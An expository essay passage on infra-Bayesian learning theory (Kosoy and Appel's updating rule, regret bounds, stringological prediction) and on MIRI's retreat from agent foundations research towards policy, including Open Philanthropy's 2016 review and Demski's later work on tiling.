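Credal sets alone fail when an agent has to update on new evidence. The 2020 introduction shows how the obvious method, updating each distribution in the set separately as a Bayesian would and then looking at the worst case again, can lead an agent to reject the plan it made before updating.

The agent will see a fair coin land and then say "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Among policies that don't randomise, saying "tails" every time is best because it has the highest worst-case average. It earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while naming the side it sees earns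 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Then the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately, "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 and 1. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

Appel and Kosoy's solution is to keep two extra numbers for each distribution. One is the probability λ that it gave to what the agent has now seen. The other is a constant b, the expected reward from everything that could have happened but didn't. The agent then compares

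λ × (expected utility from here) + b

For COPY, λ is 0.5 and b is 0.5, because saying "tails" would have earned 1 if the coin had landed tails. For REVERSE HEADS, λ is 0.5 and b is 0.25. Saying "heads" now gives 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" gives 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as it planned. With only one distribution in the set, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

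This answers Demski and Garrabrant's worry about agents that work against their future selves, but it has a drawback. Two Bayesians with the same prior and evidence reach the same beliefs whatever they want, while an infra-Bayesian's update depends on its utility function and on what it would have done in situations that never arose. adamShimi points out that the theory doesn't explain how an agent with limited computing power could work out the value of those situations.

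The worst-case rule also lets the agent handle some environments that predict its actions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Kosoy's agent considers every possible prediction but assumes that a false one would lead to infinite reward. Infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent plans as though the prediction will be correct and takes only the closed box. The method fails on a version with transparent boxes, where the contents depend on what the agent would do if it saw the $1 million. Kosoy knows two workarounds and described both as "a little hacky".

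In 2021 Kosoy returned to naturalized induction, the 2014 agenda's problem of learning about a world that contains and computes the agent. In her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis relates the physical state of the universe to the outputs of computations, rather than describing the agent's own inputs and outputs. The agent can't calculate most of these computations, so it leaves their outputs open. From such a hypothesis she derives which computations the universe is running. Roughly, a computation is running if a different output would have required a different physical state. The agent looks for itself among the running computations, and its goals are about which computations run and what they output. The theory supplies much of what Soares and Fallenstein had asked for, including a way to score an agent that has no special boundary around it. In its original form, though,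 an agent that follows the theory can't prefer that a computation not run at all, so it couldn't object to a simulation of somebody suffering.

### What the theorems cover

Kosoy judges progress largely by regret bounds, which limit how much reward a learner loses compared with a benchmark. Her 2024 thesis proves such bounds for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, without knowing how well they pay. Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set of possible outcomes, and on every round an adversary may pick any distribution from it. The benchmark is the best reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the sets from the start:

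regret = N × (best guaranteed reward per round) − expected total reward over N rounds

For a broad family of problems with a linear structure, regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips, but nobody can forecast how they will split them between the beach and the cinema, and the split may depend on the lights. The agent can learn the steady total and plan for the worst possible split. Standard bandit theory doesn't cover this example, because the split has no fixed distribution and the reward may change abruptly with the light settings.

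*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this to a general theory that includes reinforcement learning in episodes. Appel and Kosoy define a measure of how hard a class of credal-set hypotheses is to learn, and show that it largely determines whether an agent's regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, their bound on regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes T, where the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, the bound over a million episodes is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

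Part of their method resembles a prediction market, an idea they take partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor. If the hypothesis is true, its bettor makes money whenever the market's forecasts conflict with it. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win more than that total, so the forecasts can't conflict with a true hypothesis for long.

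Both works address non-realizability directly, but they use a weaker benchmark than the usual one for adversarial problems, which compares the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that in some of their problems, regret against the usual benchmark must grow exponentially with episode length. Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient. This limitation is more awkward, because the original reason for expecting non-realizability was that agents have limited computing power. A guarantee for an agent that needs too much computing power solves only part of the problem.

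*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) uses sets of labels instead of sets of probabilities. For example, a learner might predict the set of positions a car could move to next, without assuming anything about the driver. It makes a mistake if the car ends up outside the set or if the set includes a position that the true hypothesis rules out. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible mistake bound for any class of hypotheses is constant, of order √N or of order N, where N is the number of predictions. In the ordinary version, with one correct label each time, only the constant and order-N bounds occur. Kosoy says she doesn't consider the non-realizable case. The observations must always fit some hypothesis in the class, though that hypothesis can leave the driver's choices open.

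Her 2026 papers turn to computational efficiency. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) looks for predictors that run fast and have provable mistake bounds, which Solomonoff induction can't offer because nobody can run it. One of her algorithms makes on the order of m log n mistakes on a sequence of n symbols, where m is the size of the smallest program of a simple kind that builds the sequence by joining earlier pieces together. For a highly repetitive sequence of a million symbols, m might be 50, which gives about 1,000 mistakes, up to a constant factor. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) proves a bound of the same form for sequences that interleave several patterns, but without a matching limit on the predictor's memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) continues to study the trade-off between efficiency and the range of sequences a predictor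 can handle.

The first two of these papers use individual sequences and no credal sets, so they don't address non-realizability directly. The bounds hold for any sequence, but they are informative only if the whole sequence is simple in the right way. An agent in the even-bits world would get nothing useful from the bounds if the odd bits were patternless. Kosoy now has theorems about partial knowledge and theorems about fast prediction, but these results don't yet combine the two.

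### How cautious the agent is

Planning for the worst case seems likely to paralyze an agent. A reader of the 2020 introduction imagined an agent playing a gambling game while a meteor might be about to hit the house. If the agent always plans for the worst, it should stop playing and spend its time saying goodbye.

A reply in the same discussion distinguished two ways of representing the meteor. If the agent has no probability for whether the meteor is coming, the objection holds. But the agent can give 95% of its prior to a hypothesis in which the game goes on as normal and 5% to one in which anything might happen. If it dies under the second hypothesis whatever it does, that hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy and doesn't affect the choice. Saying goodbye would matter only if it took little effort.

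Kosoy's own defence is similar. The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis, but it has a prior over many hypotheses and can learn the more informative ones, so it ends up pessimistic only about what it can't learn. She uses the minimum because it ensures that, if a hypothesis is true, the agent eventually gets at least the payoff that hypothesis guarantees. Appel and Kosoy note that an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis will also take advantage of a favourable environment, since it does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis allows.

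In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much reward an agent loses by this caution. They built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent and had it choose between two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also sometimes gives a loss of 1,000. The agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but none for whether the world was safe.

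When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior put the share at 1% had a median regret of 609.6 and suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6 and suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs, and a Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian's median regret was 39.6, equal to the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times in a safe world. A Bayesian with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4.

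This doesn't refute Kosoy's defence, because Aryal and colleagues deliberately assigned no probabilities to the question of safety. They could have given the safe world a weight, as in the meteor example, but then the agent's behaviour would have depended on that weight, and the Bayesian agent failed because its weight was badly wrong. Infra-Bayesianism lets a designer choose which questions get probabilities and which get the worst case. It provides no rule for making that choice, which largely determined the result of this experiment.

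### Readers, neural networks and funding

Few people could check any of this at first. adamShimi called the sequence "really dense" and suggested setting aside up to an afternoon for his guide alone. One reviewer named it their favourite agent foundations work of 2020 "without actually understanding it". In March 2023 someone offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. The introduction now carries a notice that its notation is obsolete and that newcomers should instead read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the series that contains the example of Bob and Omega. The difficulty probably slowed others' use of the theory. Aryal and colleagues, most of them at universities, published their small experiment almost six years after the sequence.

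Their agent also shows how far the theory is from the AI systems people use. It handles only a few outcomes, has no changing state to track, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. Aryal and colleagues leave large hypothesis classes and function approximation, which is what neural networks do, to future work. Kosoy calls deep learning "incredibly successful" at predicting the next token, but says that the theory of why it generalises is in its infancy and that strong, rigorous mistake bounds are lacking. So she looks for other algorithms that come with proofs. That makes sense if such algorithms can eventually compete with neural networks, or if their theory carries over to neural networks, but none of these results shows either.

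Several institutions have hosted or funded the work. Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI when Filan interviewed her in 2021. She wrote her thesis on imprecise bandits at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, under the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz. By 2025 she was at the Technion in Haifa and at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Appel also worked, and she still used an email address at ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper acknowledges funding from MIRI, the Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. MIRI also commissioned Gelb's introduction, and Gelb continued the work at CORAL.

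## The case that the work would not pay off in time: MIRI's withdrawal

A theory of embedded agents can make AI safer only if it is ready before dangerous systems are and applies to the way people build those systems. Within two years of MIRI publishing its agenda, outsiders doubted that either condition would be met. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, set up an extensive review of MIRI's technical work to help decide how much money to give it.

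### Open Philanthropy's review

MIRI submitted five papers or results it considered noteworthy from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, including an unfinished draft by Kosoy, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. None was directly about realistic world models, the topic that included the realizability problem in the 2014 agenda.

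Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, and two later co-founders of Anthropic, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed papers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer.

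The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The concern was relevance as well as speed, since even a finished theory might not describe a neural network. Ten years later, deep learning is still the basis of the leading AI systems.

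Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It called its low estimate of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable. But it pointed out that two of the papers had led directly to logical induction, which it considered a more significant result.

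Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered the reviewers one by one. One had objected to theorems about what a reasoner does in the long run. A system with a long-run guarantee may assign certainty today to something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing time would correct it, while a system that misses a pattern can be perfectly safe if its uncertainty is well calibrated. Soares agreed that perfection wasn't the aim, and said he was using simple models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. This explains why he studied such models, but a long-run theorem still gives no assurance about a system at any particular moment.

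Another reviewer mentioned realizability only to doubt that one of the theorems was hard to prove. The reviewer wrote that realizability was already well known to protect a learner when the mix of questions it faces changes. Soares replied that the paper dealt with an unusual setting, in which a forecaster may wait a very long time to learn whether it was right, and aimed for an unusual kind of guarantee.

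Soares thought two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and those of the advisers. He thought it would be harder than they expected to align a system smarter than humans without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier than they expected for basic research to change which kind of advanced AI comes first. In his view, both sides expected that, by default, nobody would have a strong understanding of this kind for the first such systems. The second disagreement matters because if deep learning comes first whatever theorists do, a theory that only describes some other kind of system will be of little use, even if it is correct and on time.

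In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times its previous annual support. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. The grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on whatever research it preferred, and its preferences were already changing.

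### The programme that "largely failed"

Agent foundations had been MIRI's focus since 2013. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI reported that its senior staff now expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to arrive sooner than they had previously thought. That year it moved its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy programme. MIRI was in effect betting that it could change which kind of AI came first, by finding practical foundations for AI that people could align and that did not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks.

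MIRI's *2018 Update*, published on 22 November 2018, explained the new programme, invited software engineers to join, and announced that MIRI would no longer publish its research by default. *Embedded World-Models*, MIRI's most prominent public treatment of realizability, had come out only 20 days earlier, when MIRI's main effort had already been elsewhere for over a year. MIRI still described embedded agency as one of its main research priorities since 2014, but it was no longer the largest.

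The new programme lasted about four years. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that it had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Slow progress was part of the trouble, and he argued that the field was working "under a deadline", so people whose work was going slowly enough would do better to try something else. This argument can count against sound research that would eventually succeed.

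Soares's verdict was about the programme that began in 2017, not about agent foundations. MIRI had been running other research alongside that programme, which was its largest project. In the same update in which it gave up on the programme, MIRI named two pieces of this other research as its most interesting public work of the year. These were Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and infra-Bayesianism. MIRI found infra-Bayesianism interesting mainly because it seemed to apply to so many problems, and it listed non-realizability first among them.

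Despite the praise, MIRI gave agent foundations smaller-scale support in 2021 and 2022 while its leaders looked for more promising plans. The team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

### From research to policy

MIRI (2024) announced its next change of strategy in a January 2024 update by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. It now had three objectives: to get governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, to explain the danger to a broad audience, and to continue doing research. Bourgon expected the first two to take priority.

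His first reason was that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, and made it seem more plausible that dangerous AGI needed few or no further advances in algorithms. His second reason was that MIRI had become more hopeful about policy. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that opened with a question to all attendees about the probability of an AI doomsday.

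Bourgon still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse. He was comparing plans, so research could lose priority just because another plan had become more promising.

In a footnote, Bourgon reported a poll of most of MIRI's researchers from the fall of 2023. The median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. One answer of 52 years pulled up the mean, and most respondents expected AGI in under ten years. MIRI had published its agenda nine years before the poll and still had no general theory of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Another nine years at the same pace might well not have been enough, especially if engineers then needed time to apply the theory. The argument also depends on how long the research would take, and on that Bourgon offered only a general judgement that the whole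 field, MIRI included, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

Another footnote suggests a reason besides lack of time. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. If they were right, even a long pause wouldn't have justified keeping the existing team at work.

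The update also included a dissent signed "Lisa". This is almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, whom Bourgon thanked by name and whom *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) identified as the manager of MIRI's research programme. Thiergart supported a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's greater strength in the longer run was research. However, the research she preferred differed from the Agent Foundations team's. She wanted more experimental staff and more technical work on safety standards, and she wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to provide theoretical frameworks for regulators and AI companies.

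In April 2024, MIRI still said that it supported various technical research programmes. In its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but MIRI explained that, as AI advanced rapidly, they had come to doubt that such research would produce important results in time.

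MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which a nonprofit receives and manages money for a project that isn't itself a nonprofit. They decided it was best to part ways. They praised the team's "stellar work" and its attempt to solve one of humanity's most important problems.

MIRI made a judgement about a whole type of research that included work on realizability. Neither the January update nor the June announcement mentions realizability itself, and MIRI didn't say that the problem was unimportant, solved or shown to be unsolvable. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly", though it continued to support some of this research.

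### What a pause would be for

MIRI also posted the June newsletter on the forum LessWrong, where one reader was surprised that an organisation campaigning for a pause would stop hosting people who could make use of that pause. The reader argued that if smarter humans were going to solve alignment later, they would surely want as much earlier work as possible.

Another reader put this as a product that MIRI should try to make as large as it can:

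length of the delay × rate of useful insights

By this measure, a ten-year pause in which nobody learns anything is worth less than a two-year pause in which researchers make steady progress. But the formula assumes that the pause ends at a fixed time. MIRI wanted an indefinite halt, which would let people start the research later and still finish it. The same reader thought that ignoring the rate of insights made sense only if the halt was nearly complete and indefinite, and saw no clear way to get such a halt. Even with an indefinite halt, the interruption would set the research back, because researchers who leave a small field take unpublished knowledge with them.

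Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said its leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he thought it was good that the work existed. The official explanation, a shortage of time, applies to all alignment research, so it can't explain on its own why MIRI dropped this team and kept other projects. The leaders must also have thought that agent foundations was less promising than the projects they kept.

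Some readers welcomed the split. One thought the researchers might find it easier to raise money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics. Another had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team, and concluded that it would be healthier for the researchers to have an organisation that believed in their work. That reader had spent several weeks helping them look for fiscal sponsorship, which seemed likely to work for most of them as individuals, but they hadn't agreed on a leader or a shared agenda.

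### Whether theory could speed up

The argument from time depends on theoretical progress staying slow. A reader of the January update doubted that it would, because conceptual breakthroughs often look sudden from outside, and cited Newton, Darwin and Einstein. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, the medium thought to carry light, before special relativity made it unnecessary. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and thought this was too little evidence for despair.

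That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats ten slow years as proof that the problem can't be solved, but a weaker reason to expect a solution by a particular date. Famous breakthroughs are a selected sample, and Darwin worked on his theory for about twenty years before publishing it. The argument does support the reader's suggestion of funding more people with different starting assumptions, since a breakthrough may depend more on someone having the right idea than on total hours of work.

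AI could also speed up the work. The reader who had drafted the open letter wanted this kind of theory to be ready for a period when AI systems can do much of the research but people can still direct them. AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so the idea now looks much less speculative than it did in 2024.

Some questions about embedded agents are precise enough to give to such a system. One is whether Wyeth and Hutter's repair to joint AIXI also works in environments with randomness. Naturalized induction is harder to hand over, because much of the difficulty is in finding the right definitions. A theorem-proving system can't settle a question that nobody has been able to state, although it may help people test possible definitions much faster. This makes the earlier conceptual work more valuable, which is a good reason to have kept a few people working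 on it.

But the same progress supports MIRI's pessimism. AI that can solve famous open problems is closer to the kind of system the theory was supposed to prepare for, and companies can use it to improve AI as well as to study it. Faster mathematics helps only if the theory is finished, and engineers learn how to apply it, before AI becomes too powerful to correct. Faster mathematics also does not address the concern Open Philanthropy's advisers had in 2016 that a good theory of ideal agents may still explain little about neural networks.

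### Demski's work after MIRI

Demski described the parting more bluntly than MIRI had. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (8 August 2024), he wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for just over a month. The discussions leading up to the decision had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year.

Demski planned to continue with agent foundations but to do it more openly. MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling burned out, and he thought it slowed research by cutting off feedback. He wrote that people at MIRI had assumed that if they came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but it was never clear to him what. The old strategy has this problem even if there is plenty of time, because a theory that nobody outside MIRI can read is unlikely to change how companies build AI.

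His main subject is tiling, the question of whether an agent that can modify itself will keep the properties that make it safe. A property tiles if an agent that has it, and whose successor has it too, will never make a change that removes it. The hard part is trusting a successor without predicting everything it will do. People can trust a chess program to win without knowing its moves, because they know its goal and know that it plays well. One theory of decision-making has a simple tiling result, but it requires the agent to reason about its future actions in detail. Demski wants a result that works without such detailed predictions, for agents that are uncertain about the consequences of what they know.

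Demski's later grant request on the funding site Manifund, *Understanding Trust*, shows how little money there was for this work. He asked for $144,000 for a year, including health insurance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given him $10,000 while it considered his application, then turned him down. Patreon supporters were giving him about $2,000 a month. One private donor was willing to provide $100,000, but arranging the transfer took about six months. Demski took on four students through the AI Safety Camp programme, and they helped him improve his latest paper. He knew of nobody besides his students who was still working on tiling.

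He also conceded much of the argument that the work would not pay off in time. Progress had been slow and might stay slow, and abstract research of this kind often takes decades to find practical uses. AI might soon speed up the research, but perhaps too late. He still thought too few people were working on it, because it directly addresses when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

Little of this plan is about realizability. Tiling continues the work on trusting a smarter successor, which both the 2014 agenda and "Embedded Agency" treated as a separate topic from realizability. The two problems overlap in logical uncertainty, which affects an agent's predictions of its own future choices as well as its predictions of the world. Demski mentions infra-Bayesianism once, as a possible source of insight into making agents tile when they deliberately avoid pushing an imperfect goal to its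 extreme.
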